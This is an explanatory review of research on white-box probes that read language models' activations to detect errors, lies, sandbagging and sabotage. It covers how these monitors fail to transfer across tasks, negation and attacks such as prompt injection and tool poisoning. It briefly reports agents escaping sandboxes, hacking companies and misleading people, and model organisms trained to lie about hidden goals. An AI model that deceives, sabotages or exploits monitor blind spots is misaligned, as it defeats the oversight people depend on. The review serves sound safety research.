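# Do white-box monitors trained on one failure type transfer to others?

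## What is a white-box monitor, and what counts as transfer?

A white-box monitor is a detector that checks a language model's internal computations for signs of a failure, such as a factual error, a guess, a lie or an act of sabotage. A black-box monitor uses only text. It is usually a second language model that is asked whether anything in the transcript looks wrong. White-box monitors add little computation because they reuse what the monitored model has already computed. They may also detect failures that the text doesn't reveal, since a liar and an honest speaker can write the same sentence.

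Researchers train a white-box monitor on labelled examples of one failure and usually want to use it on another. It is much harder to collect even a few dozen transcripts in which a model schemes against its developers than to collect thousands of false statements about cities. So a monitor's value depends heavily on its transfer, meaning its performance on data that differ in some stated way from its training data.

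### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) studied two models with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, so a ten-token sentence produces over a million numbers. Few of these numbers have an obvious meaning individually. The working assumption is that combinations of them do, and that the 4,096-dimensional space of activations contains a direction with true sentences towards one end and false sentences towards the other.

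A probe is a small classifier trained to find such a direction. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) train probes in a typical way. They ask a model questions and save the activation at the end of each answer, at one fixed layer. A second language model compares each answer with a reference answer and marks it right or wrong. They then fit a logistic regression that predicts the mark from the activation, leaving the monitored model unchanged.

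If h is the activation, the probe's output is

p = σ(w·h + b)

where w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Take a toy activation with two numbers, h = (1.5, 0.5), and a probe with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. Then w·h + b = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82, which is the probe's estimate of the probability of failure. Training adjusts w and b until the failures in the training data score high and everything else scores low.

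Two other recipes compute w directly from averages:

- **Difference of means:** w = μ_fail − μ_ok, the arrow from the average non-failure activation to the average failure activation.
- **Linear discriminant analysis:** w = Σ⁻¹(μ_fail − μ_ok), the same arrow corrected by Σ, the covariance of the activations within each class.

Choosing between them already requires an assumption about transfer. If the direction for an irrelevant feature, such as sentence length, partly overlaps with the truth direction, the Σ⁻¹ correction tilts the probe to cancel the overlap. This helps as long as new data vary in the same way as the training data. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) therefore applied the correction only to held-out examples from the training dataset, and used the plain difference of means everywhere else.

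Some probes are larger. Azaria and Mitchell's is a neural network with three hidden layers, and *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trains a small transformer that reads many tokens and several layers at once.

### AUROC and inversion

The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen non-failure. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

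Suppose a probe gives three wrong answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three correct answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a wrong answer with a correct one. The errors at 0.9 and 0.7 outscore all three correct answers, and the error at 0.4 outscores two of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. On a new task, the same probe gives the errors 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the correct answers 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The error scores higher in only one pair (0.5 against 0.4), so the AUROC is 1/9.

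This is an inversion, meaning that the AUROC is well below 0.5 and the monitor ranks failures as safer than non-failures. Someone using this probe to choose which answers to double-check would do better choosing at random.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found inversions this bad in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained probes on examples of honest and deceptive responses, then tested them on a model that denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions it could answer. Their logistic probe scored 0.14 at one layer and 0.13 at a deeper one. A probe trained on half of the new dataset, using activations from after a follow-up question about deception, scored about 0.95 on the other half. So the activations could separate the lies from the honest answers, but the transferred probe mostly got them backwards.

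A low AUROC is therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped representing the truth, as Jayabahu (2026) argues in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. Reversing a score with AUROC *a* gives 1 − *a*, so the 1/9 above becomes 8/9. Jayabahu trained a probe on cases where the true answer always matched the answer the task called for, so the training data could not show which of the two it had learned. On cases where the two were always opposite, its AUROC was 0.006. Reversing the score doesn't solve the problem in practice, because the operator has to know that the probe has inverted. That requires labelled examples of the new failure, and an operator with plenty of those could train on them instead.

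AUROC also doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, which is why Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) prefer it to accuracy in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. One of Azaria and Mitchell's probes ranked sentences decently but had the wrong threshold. On sentences the model had written itself, the probe's AUROC was 0.76, but its accuracy was only 64% with the threshold at 0.5. After they used some of the sentences to pick a better threshold, about 0.88, accuracy on the rest was 71%.

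However, a working monitor needs a cut-off, and a monitor with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If one action in a thousand is sabotage, and a monitor catches 90% of sabotage while flagging 3% of harmless actions, about 97% of its alarms will be false.

### What the monitors should detect

Papers on "truth probes" and "deception probes" use labels that record quite different things.

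| Target | What counts as a failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The model reads a sentence that is false | "Ice sinks in water due to its higher density" |
| Wrong answer | The model's own answer is incorrect | A slip in a maths word problem |
| Uncertainty | The model has no settled answer | Three different dates on three tries |
| Lie | The model asserts something it believes to be false | Denying a hidden goal that it has |
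| Sycophancy | The model changes its answer to agree with the user | Endorsing a user's mistake after answering correctly |
| Sandbagging | The model deliberately performs below its ability | Choosing a weak chess move to keep its rating down |
| Strategic deception | The model misleads someone in pursuit of a goal, with or without a false statement | Hiding a skill from evaluators in order to get deployed |
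| Sabotage | An agent covertly works against its user's task | Pursuing a secret side task while doing the assigned one |

Some of these overlap. Azizian and colleagues call their wrong-answer detectors uncertainty probes, although a model can be confident in a wrong answer or unsure of a right one. Sycophancy counts as lying only if it is defined strictly, as in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), as agreeing with a claim the model knows to be false. A model that wavers before siding with the user may not have held a firm belief.

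The distinction that matters most for transfer is between an honest error and a lie. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model answers "Sydney." To classify this answer, we need to know what the model believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it toward another. They ask the model several times in neutral wording, then compare its answers with what it says under pressure. The Sydney answer is an honest error if the model also gives it when asked neutrally. It is a lie if the model answers Canberra to the neutral questions and switches to Sydney only when its instructions cast it as a salesman for Sydney hotels.

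The sentence is the same in both cases, but a probe's response depends on what it tracks. A probe that tracks a mismatch between what the model says and what it believes should fire on the lie but not on the honest error. A probe that tracks doubt might do the opposite if the mistaken model was guessing. Either probe could score very well on its own training data.

Hollinsworth and colleagues test a real version of this using model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a bad behaviour in order to study it. Two of these models deny having a particular hidden goal, but one of them does have it and is lying.

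Strategic deception is even harder to label because it adds a motive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve the term for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably doesn't qualify. They compare such conditioned responses to an opossum playing dead. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts on a belief about what the opponent will think.

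Hollinsworth and colleagues train on knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false, regardless of motive. This definition leaves out misleading statements that are true. Even this simpler label is noisy. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their candidate lies with full background information, about a quarter of the labels changed.

### Kinds of shift

Datasets differ in who wrote the text, which is easy to overlook. Text is on-policy if the monitored model generated it and off-policy if it came from another source. Off-policy data are easy to obtain and can be reused across models, since "Ice sinks in water" is false whichever model processes it. Hollinsworth and colleagues' training set of 163,016 transcripts is entirely off-policy for almost all the models they probe. But a model that processes a false sentence isn't asserting it, and a monitor in use has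 to classify the model's own assertions.

Azaria and Mitchell ran an early test of this gap. They trained a probe on ready-made sentences and tested it on 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7b, one of the models they studied. Its accuracy was 60%, compared with an average of 71% on unseen topics. Part of the drop may come from the generated sentences being vaguer. For example, the study's judges marked as false a claim that Lima gets an hour of sunshine a day, which Azaria and Mitchell say is true in winter.

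Other experiments change one or more of the following:

- **Subject:** from statements about cities to statements about chemical elements.
- **Task:** from trivia questions to arithmetic.
- **Wording:** from plain statements to negated ones, or from one system prompt to another.
- **Model:** from the model that supplied the training activations to a different one, or to a later version of the same one.
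- **Kind of failure:** from errors to lies, from lies told on instruction to lies that training has instilled, or from lies to sabotage.

The categories overlap. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) covers claims about the physical world, logic ("99 < 100") and fiction ("Peter Pan can fly"), and moving between these could count as a change of subject or a change in what "true" means. Going from sentences about capital cities to a coding agent's sabotage changes nearly everything on the list at once, so if a monitor fails to transfer, it is hard to tell which change caused the failure.

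The change in the kind of failure is the one safety researchers can't avoid. Smith and colleagues argued in November 2025 that the field lacked examples anyone could confidently label as strategic deception, and thought it quite possible that models of the time never engaged in it in natural settings. By October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues could point to several incidents in which agents escaped their sandboxes, hacked companies and tried to mislead people. But they also report that models rarely deceive spontaneously, and they had to elicit lies with deception games, instructions, pressure and disreputable personas. A few incidents aren't enough to train a monitor, particularly when someone must first establish what the model believed in each.

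Developers therefore train monitors on failures they can stage and hope the monitors transfer to real ones. Smith and colleagues grant that they might, but argue that nobody can check without trustworthy examples of real failures. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tries to narrow this gap with 13 model organisms whose hidden beliefs show up in their written reasoning, so detectors can at least be tested on more reliable examples.

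### The early results

Azaria and Mitchell reasoned that a model needs some internal record of whether a sentence is true in order to predict what follows it. For example, a correction is more likely to follow "The sun orbits the Earth" than "The Earth orbits the sun". They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, trained a probe on five, and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B, using the best layer for each. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few solved examples in the prompt, gave about 54%. Although the paper's title refers to lying, the models in the main experiment were reading false sentences that people had compiled.

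Marks and Tegmark used larger Llama 2 models and simpler sentences, and found directions in activation space that separate true statements from false ones, which they called truth directions. In the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on number comparisons ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did poorly, so the truth probes were detecting more than plausibility.

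They also added a truth direction to the model's activations on false sentences. In the best case, this moved the 13-billion-parameter model's output 85% of the way from its usual value for false statements to its usual value for true ones. This suggests that the model uses the direction, which a probe's accuracy alone can't show.

A general lie detector now seemed feasible. If a model represents falsehood in the same way across subjects, a monitor could detect that representation as the model makes an assertion, regardless of why the model was lying. But there were doubts from the start. Azaria and Mitchell's probes performed poorly on sentences containing "not", and researchers still dispute whether there is one truth direction or many.

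Marks and Tegmark made a narrower claim, limiting "truth" to simple factual statements. They explicitly set aside three questions that a monitor in use would face: whether a model answers questions correctly, whether it is being deceptive, and whether it is merely obeying an instruction to answer wrongly.

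## Does a probe trained on one kind of error find another?

A probe trained on a model's wrong answers to one kind of question usually detects wrong answers to similar questions, but it can do no better than chance on very different ones. Most of an assistant's mistakes will be honest errors, which ought to be the easiest failures to monitor because anyone with an answer key can collect thousands of them without establishing what the model believed.

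### From one set of questions to another

Azizian and colleagues tested three small models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B) on seven datasets of questions with known answers. NQ, SimpleQA, TriviaQA and SQuAD contain general-knowledge questions, and the last two also supply a passage to read with each question. BioASQ covers biology, SVAMP contains simple arithmetic problems, and GSM8K contains longer maths word problems. Azizian and colleagues trained a separate probe on each dataset and scored every probe on all seven. The scores form a transfer matrix, with one row for each test task and one column for each training task.

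In the matrix for Qwen's last layer, probes trained on TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA worked on one another's questions. Probes transferred poorly to and from biology and mathematics, and most other pairings also had much lower AUROC than a probe trained on the test task itself. The other two models gave similar results, as did an earlier layer and a neighbouring token, so the pattern doesn't depend on one choice of layer or token.

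The groups of tasks that probes transfer between are easier to describe after seeing the results than to predict. For example, TriviaQA resembles SQuAD in format, since both supply a passage, but its probe closely resembled the one for NQ, which supplies none.

Azizian and colleagues reviewed eleven earlier papers that tested transfer, and described the results as promising in two, mixed in four and generally negative in five. Two newer experiments had mostly negative results. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trains detectors on two question-answering datasets and tests them on a third. Neither a linear probe nor the paper's more elaborate method transferred robustly, probably because the datasets differed in both answer format and type of error. *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (2026) tests probes that read a Gemma-3 model just before it starts to answer.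 The best reached an AUROC of 0.69 on medical questions and 0.81 on questions whose answer is a span of a supplied passage, but transfer from one family of tasks to the other averaged near chance.

### When the task gets harder

Datasets like these differ in many ways. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tried to vary only the difficulty. Like Marks and Tegmark's probes, theirs predict whether a statement the model reads is true. The easiest statements give one fact ("The city of Paris is in France"). Harder ones negate a fact, join two facts with "and", or give a count ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille"). The hardest statements list five cities, or list six and give counts for two countries. All of them use the same geography, so the harder versions require more work from the model but no more knowledge.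 A second set of statements uses arithmetic, from "37 + 15 = 52" to equations with two and three operations.

At layer 25 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on single facts also worked on negated and paired facts, but it did much worse on counts over five cities. Training on a harder task, counts over two cities, didn't fix this. That probe had an AUROC of 0.57 on counts over five cities, whereas a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. The activations therefore held a usable signal that the transferred probe mostly missed.

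A model can check "exactly 2" over a list of two cities by looking up two facts, without counting, even though the two-city sentences look almost the same as the five-city ones. Poulis and colleagues found that performance started to drop at lists of three, where this shortcut stops working.

The arithmetic results are harder to interpret. A probe trained on two-operation equations scored below 0.65 on three-operation ones, but perhaps no linear probe could have done much better. The activations for true and false three-operation equations overlapped heavily, and with one of the prompts, even a probe trained on three-operation equations scored only 0.59.

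In the most surprising transfer, a probe trained only on one-operation equations averaged 0.96 on the single, negated and paired city facts. The change of subject did almost no harm, whereas a probe trained only on cities failed when a list had three more names. This fits the idea that the probe's direction marks statements the model can settle in a step or two. Statement length could also explain the results, because the harder statements are longer, as Poulis and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested only models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. A stronger model might count five cities as easily as these models look up two, so the boundary between easy and hard statements could move.

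### Simple facts as training data

Probes sometimes do better on a task when they are trained on a different one. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple factual statements about six topics, including cities, chemical elements and inventors, and tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Llama 3.1 8B read each question once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, and the probes had to distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. Probes trained on the simple statements generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU.

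Bao and colleagues don't establish why. The MMLU probes may have had too little data, with about 4,000 training examples to fit 4,096 weights. The quality of the labels may also matter. An 8-billion-parameter model has learned where Paris is, so for city statements the label "true" matches what the model represents. It often hasn't learned the answers to expert questions, so the labels for those may have no counterpart in its activations. If so, easy examples make better training data than hard ones, even for a probe that will be used on hard ones.

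This result seems to contradict Azizian and colleagues' matrix, but the wrong answers in the two experiments came from different sources. In the MMLU test, the experimenters supplied them, and the model may well have recognised many of them as wrong. In Azizian and colleagues' tests, the model had produced every wrong answer itself, so it had found each one likely.

In a harder test, Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each TriviaQA question from the model and kept only those that a probe trained on simple facts rated as probably true. Accuracy rose from 55.29% to 64.06%, with 80.26% of the answers kept. These figures imply that the probe rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones. This filtering is useful for improving a batch of answers, but the probe is a weak safeguard because it lets through almost two-thirds of the errors.

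The results also depended on the model. Probes trained on affirmative statements transferred to negated ones on none of the six topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 3.1 8B, and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. Success only required an AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level. Still, the trend suggests that some transfer failures are due to weak models and will become less common as models improve.

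### Probes for uncertainty

A correctness probe needs an answer key for its training data. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to predict the model's uncertainty, which requires no key. Their measure of uncertainty is semantic entropy. To compute it, they sample ten answers to the same question and use another language model to group the answers that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

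H = −Σ p_k log p_k

Ten answers that all mean Paris give an entropy of H = 0. Five answers of Naples, three of Rome and two of Berlin give H ≈ 1.03, and ten different cities give H ≈ 2.30. Kossen and colleagues pick a threshold that splits the training questions into high and low entropy, then fit a logistic regression probe that predicts the class from the activation for a single answer. Once trained, the probe needs no repeated sampling.

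The paper compared how well entropy probes and correctness probes detect wrong answers on four question-answering datasets. When the test task resembled the training data, the two types performed about equally well. On tasks absent from training, the entropy probes had a higher AUROC in all six combinations of model and answer length, by 0.02 to 0.11. Sampling ten answers and computing the entropy directly worked better than either probe but took roughly ten times as much computation.

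Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that uncertainty is a property of the model itself, so the model's activations should record it more reliably than they record whether an answer matches an external key. In support of this, their probes predicted entropy considerably better than correctness probes predicted correctness. The second is that correctness probes learn shortcuts. If a model is bad at questions on one subject, a probe can score well in training by recognising the subject, which doesn't help on a dataset without that subject.

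Kossen and colleagues suspect that entropy probes for Llama 2 7B also used a shortcut, scoring so well on BioASQ partly by recognising the question type. BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings and therefore low entropy. But a separate check suggests that the probes track more than question type. When the researchers added a helpful passage to TriviaQA questions, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although its training data included no questions with passages.

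Another approach is to probe the model before it answers. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained difference-of-means probes to predict, from the activation at a question's last token, whether the model would answer correctly. They trained the probes on TriviaQA questions and tested them on other material, using six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their baseline was a classifier trained on a numerical summary of the question's text, without access to the model's activations. The ranges below cover the six models.

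| Test questions | Probe's AUROC | Text classifier's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (the training task) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The text classifier was slightly better than the probe on TriviaQA for most models, but worse almost everywhere else outside GSM8K. It had presumably learned which trivia questions are hard, which didn't help it with sums. The probe's success on sums suggests that it detected something about the model's own competence. For the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, however, asking it for its confidence gave a more informative signal about sums than the probe did (0.91 against 0.84).

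Probes trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well on it, even though they read only the question, before any slip could have happened. The information was therefore present before the answer began, but the direction learned from trivia didn't capture it. Together with the results for sums and cities, this suggests that one-step arithmetic shares a signal with factual recall and that longer calculations don't. SVAMP is a partial exception, because its problems are simple but stayed isolated in Azizian and colleagues' matrix.

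### Confident mistakes

Uncertainty and error are different targets for a probe, as can be seen in the answers it misses. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' experiment, some models answered "I don't know" although the prompt pressed them for an answer, and these questions had the lowest scores. Mistral 7B's claim that A. A. Milne was born in 1892, rather than 1882, was among the wrong answers with the highest scores. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues concluded that the direction they had trained on correctness could equally be a direction for confidence.

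A semantic entropy probe misses, by design, wrong answers that a model gives consistently. If a model gives the same wrong date ten times, the semantic entropy is 0, and the training label marks the question as safe. Better transfer can't help, because even a probe that predicted entropy perfectly on every task would fail to flag the answer.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents cases in which a model gives a wrong answer with high probability and low semantic entropy even though it has the knowledge to answer correctly. A sizeable share of the wrong answers had high certainty. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes between errors that vary from sample to sample, confabulations, and cases where the model doesn't know the answer. Detectors based on uncertainty gave their highest scores to the last group, which the paper doesn't count as hallucinations. In one setting,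 they missed 50.4% of the confabulations. A detector can therefore score well on a benchmark mainly by detecting questions the model can't answer.

Of the uncertainty signals in that comparison, those read from the model's internal activations were the best at detecting confabulations, and the model's stated confidence was the worst. So a confident mistake can leave some trace in the activations. A probe is more likely to detect that trace if its training labels mark confident mistakes as failures, which entropy labels do not.

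### Wrong tool calls

Language models increasingly act through tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs, such as asking a banking system to send a payment. Unlike a trivia answer, a tool call can name a tool that doesn't exist, leave out a required field or enter the wrong payment amount.

In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes trained on some kinds of error find others. They ran 18 models on 750 requests each and dropped the models that made too many mistakes. One set of probes was trained on wrong values, missing fields and syntax errors, then tested on unnecessary calls, invented tools or fields, and values of the wrong data type. Another set did the reverse. For many of the models, the AUROC was above 0.75 in both directions. Probes on models with 70 billion parameters scored about 0.05 to 0.1 higher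 than probes on models with about 8 billion.

Yeats and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes read a general representation of an incorrect call. The probes may instead have learned which requests on this benchmark are hard, since a hard request can produce any type of mistake. A second test gives this explanation some support. The researchers kept the type of error the same, a wrong value in the right field, but trained the probe on one dataset of requests and tested it on another. The AUROC peaked at 0.70 to 0.75, whereas probes trained and tested on the larger dataset had scored above 0.9. In these experiments, changing the source of requests seems to have hurt performance at least as much as changing the type of error. The numbers for the largest models are also uncertain, because each made only about 65 to 115 mistakes in total.

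An agent may also encounter text written to mislead it. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks that can include attacks on the agent. They trained probes only on ordinary runs, then tested them on ordinary runs and on three types of attack. The data cover 96 groups of tasks, and no probe was tested on a task used to train it. A step counted as an error if the model's tool calls didn't match the benchmark's reference calls.

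They compared the probe with simple measures of uncertainty that don't use internal activations. One is the entropy of the model's probabilities for each token of the call, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Each cell below gives the probe's AUROC, then the entropy measure's.

| Model | Ordinary runs | Prompt injection | System override | Tool poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
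| GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.68 / 0.72 | 0.62 / 0.71 | 0.71 / 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.62 / 0.80 | 0.64 / 0.82 | 0.58 / 0.78 | 0.64 / 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.70 / 0.74 | 0.70 / 0.76 | 0.43 / 0.76 | 0.73 / 0.76 |

The probe performed worse in all twelve cells. It also performed worse in every cell than a closely related measure, the average log-probability of the call's tokens. After correction for multiple comparisons, the differences were statistically significant only for Qwen 2.5 14B under system override, where the probe performed below chance.

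This is only partly a failure of transfer. The probe already did worse than the entropy measure on ordinary runs, and prompt injection and tool poisoning hardly changed its scores. Its design probably limited it, since Bhandari and Lingthep read the last layer just before the call began, while the entropy measure used the whole call. Yeats and colleagues read the activation at the end of the call and found that middle to late layers worked best. Their probes beat a measure based on the same token probabilities, though by less in the largest models. The drop under system override is different because the entropy measure held up there. Bhandari and Lingthep do not settle the cause. This matters to operators because a monitor is most important during an attack, and the probe's performance on ordinary runs did not predict the drop.

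### Failures in long reasoning

Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, and a wrong answer at the end can have different causes. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, had Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters attempt hard maths problems. They then restarted each failed attempt from many points along the way, several times from each, to see how often the model could still reach the right answer. This let them sort the failures:

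- **Capability gap:** the model almost never succeeds, even from the start of the problem.
- **Derailment** (the paper calls it a PIT): success is possible up to some step and almost never happens after it.
- **Near miss:** success remains possible from every point tested, although this attempt ended wrongly.

"Almost never" means an estimated success rate of at most 10%.

A probe trained in the usual way, with the correctness of the final answer as its only label, had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the written text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger, so reading the activations added little.

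The probe missed some types of failure much more often than others. In the larger model, with a cut-off of 0.5, it passed 81% of derailments as probably correct and a nearly identical share of capability gaps, but only 47% of near misses. High miss rates are unsurprising at that cut-off because most attempts had succeeded, but the gap between failure types is harder to explain. After Subhnil and colleagues controlled for attempt length, problem difficulty and other factors, the probe was still 12.5 percentage points more likely to pass derailments than near misses. In the smaller model, the difference was 3.7 points.

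A near miss is an attempt that could easily have ended differently, while after a derailment the model reaches a wrong answer nearly every time. So the probe was better at catching failures where the model's answers vary, much as an uncertainty measure would be, even though its training labels treated all wrong answers alike. Subhnil and colleagues don't test this interpretation. They do show that the activations allow another ordering, because a second probe trained on them rated derailments as less likely to be correct than near misses. That probe's training labels were based on the restarts, and its design differed in some other ways.

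Finding the step at which an attempt went wrong was even harder. Derailments typically happen 70 to 75% of the way through, so a rule that always guesses a fixed fraction of the attempt's length does fairly well. In the smaller model, a probe trained to locate the step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs. An average of five such probes did beat it under one of two training variants, so the activations seem to hold some information about the step. The labels may be too noisy to show how much, because they are based on a handful of restarts at every second step.

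### How far similarity predicts transfer

Across Azizian and colleagues' pairs of tasks, the more alike two probes' weights were, the better each did on the other's task. The correlation was 0.59, which accounts for about 35% of the variation in how much AUROC a transferred probe lost. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) also finds nearly unrelated directions for factual, specialist and calibration tasks. Similarity therefore predicts transfer, but only loosely, and it is of limited use in advance because comparing weights requires a probe for each task. Someone who can train a probe on the new task doesn't need to transfer one. An operator who can't has to judge by subject and format, and would have expected easy transfer from two-city counts to five-city counts and little from sums to cities.

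Transfer sometimes works only one way, which similarity also can't explain, because the distance between two tasks and the angle between their probes are the same both ways. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports on probes that predict how a model will evaluate its own answer. A probe trained on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, scored 0.934 on TriviaQA, close to the 0.986 of a probe trained on TriviaQA itself. The TriviaQA probe scored only 0.587 on MNLI. The paper's explanation is that MNLI yields a general direction for evaluation, while the TriviaQA direction is too specific to that task. The choice of training task may therefore matter as much as its closeness to the target. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues reached a compatible result. Of their datasets, TriviaQA, which has varied questions, gave the direction that transferred best,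 while directions from narrower sets, such as cities or birth years, transferred well only in some cases.

Transfer also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tests correctness probes on the same three datasets in three models. In Llama, probes beat a baseline of always guessing the more common label by 18.9 percentage points on the dataset they were trained on and by 15.2 on the others. In Gemma and Qwen, transferred probes did worse on average than that baseline, although Gemma's probes worked well on the datasets they were trained on. Because the datasets were the same for all three models, the difference must come from how each model represents correctness.

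Some of the loss may come from the training data rather than from differences between the tasks. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) found that transfer between datasets improved when the training labels were balanced so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising certain answers. It also found that small non-linear probes beat linear ones in five of six transfer tests.

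## Does a probe survive a change of wording, prompt or layer?

A probe can fail on facts from its own training data if someone adds the word "not". It can also fail on an unchanged sentence if the prompt around it changes. Many of these failures come from gaps in the training data, and training on more varied text often fixes them. Typos and translation are harder to correct for, because even probes trained on the altered text perform worse.

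### Negated sentences

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for a larger model, LLaMA 30b. On subjects absent from training, the probes were 81–83% accurate for scientific facts and 72–77% for companies, depending on the layer. When Levinstein and Herrmann negated statements from both sets, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41% for the facts and 43–56% for the companies, where guessing would give about 50%.

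In the next, easier test, the training data included the affirmative version of every test sentence, as well as negated sentences on the other subject. Accuracy was still only 53 to 63%.

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably not found a representation of truth. They listed other features that would fit the training data equally well, such as "true and contains no negation". That feature doesn't explain the lowest scores, though. A probe that used it would label every negated sentence false and be right about half the time, but a probe with 37% accuracy tends to get negated sentences backwards. This would happen if, for example, the probe detected whether the subject and the rest of the sentence belong together, regardless of "not". The earth and orbiting the sun belong together in both example sentences, but only the affirmative one is true.

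A probe trained on negated sentences can still fail if the training method lets it learn negation instead of truth. Contrast-consistent search trains a probe without truth labels, using pairs of a sentence and its negation. It rewards the probe for giving the two sentences confident scores that add up to 1. A probe can do this by detecting truth, but also by detecting the word "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on their pairs, the probe for the last layer gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035. It had learned to detect negation, and its accuracy on truth was 55%.

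### A second direction for polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation in 2024 that many later papers use. A sentence's polarity is whether it is affirmative or negated. Let τ be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. On their account, the activation for a sentence is roughly

a = μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

where μ is the average activation for sentences of that topic and polarity. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, along which true and false sentences separate in the same way whatever their polarity. Along t_P, they also separate, but the order reverses when the sentence is negated.

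A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can't distinguish the two directions, because p is always +1 and τp therefore equals τ. Suppose that training produces a probe with the score τ + 2τp, where a high score means "true":

| Sentence | τ | p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | −1 |
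| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The probe's score is 3τ for affirmative sentences and −τ for negated ones. Its AUROC is therefore 1 on affirmative sentences and 0 on negated ones, where its ranking is completely inverted. A probe with the score τ + 0.5τp would fit the affirmative sentences just as well, but it would also rank the negated ones correctly, because their score would be 0.5τ. So whether a probe inverts depends on how heavily it weights t_P relative to t_G.

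Up to a constant factor, the truth direction is t_A = t_G + t_P for affirmative sentences and t_N = t_G − t_P for negated ones. Their dot product is |t_G|² − |t_P|², which is negative when t_P is longer than t_G. In that case, a difference-of-means probe that uses t_A inverts on negated sentences.

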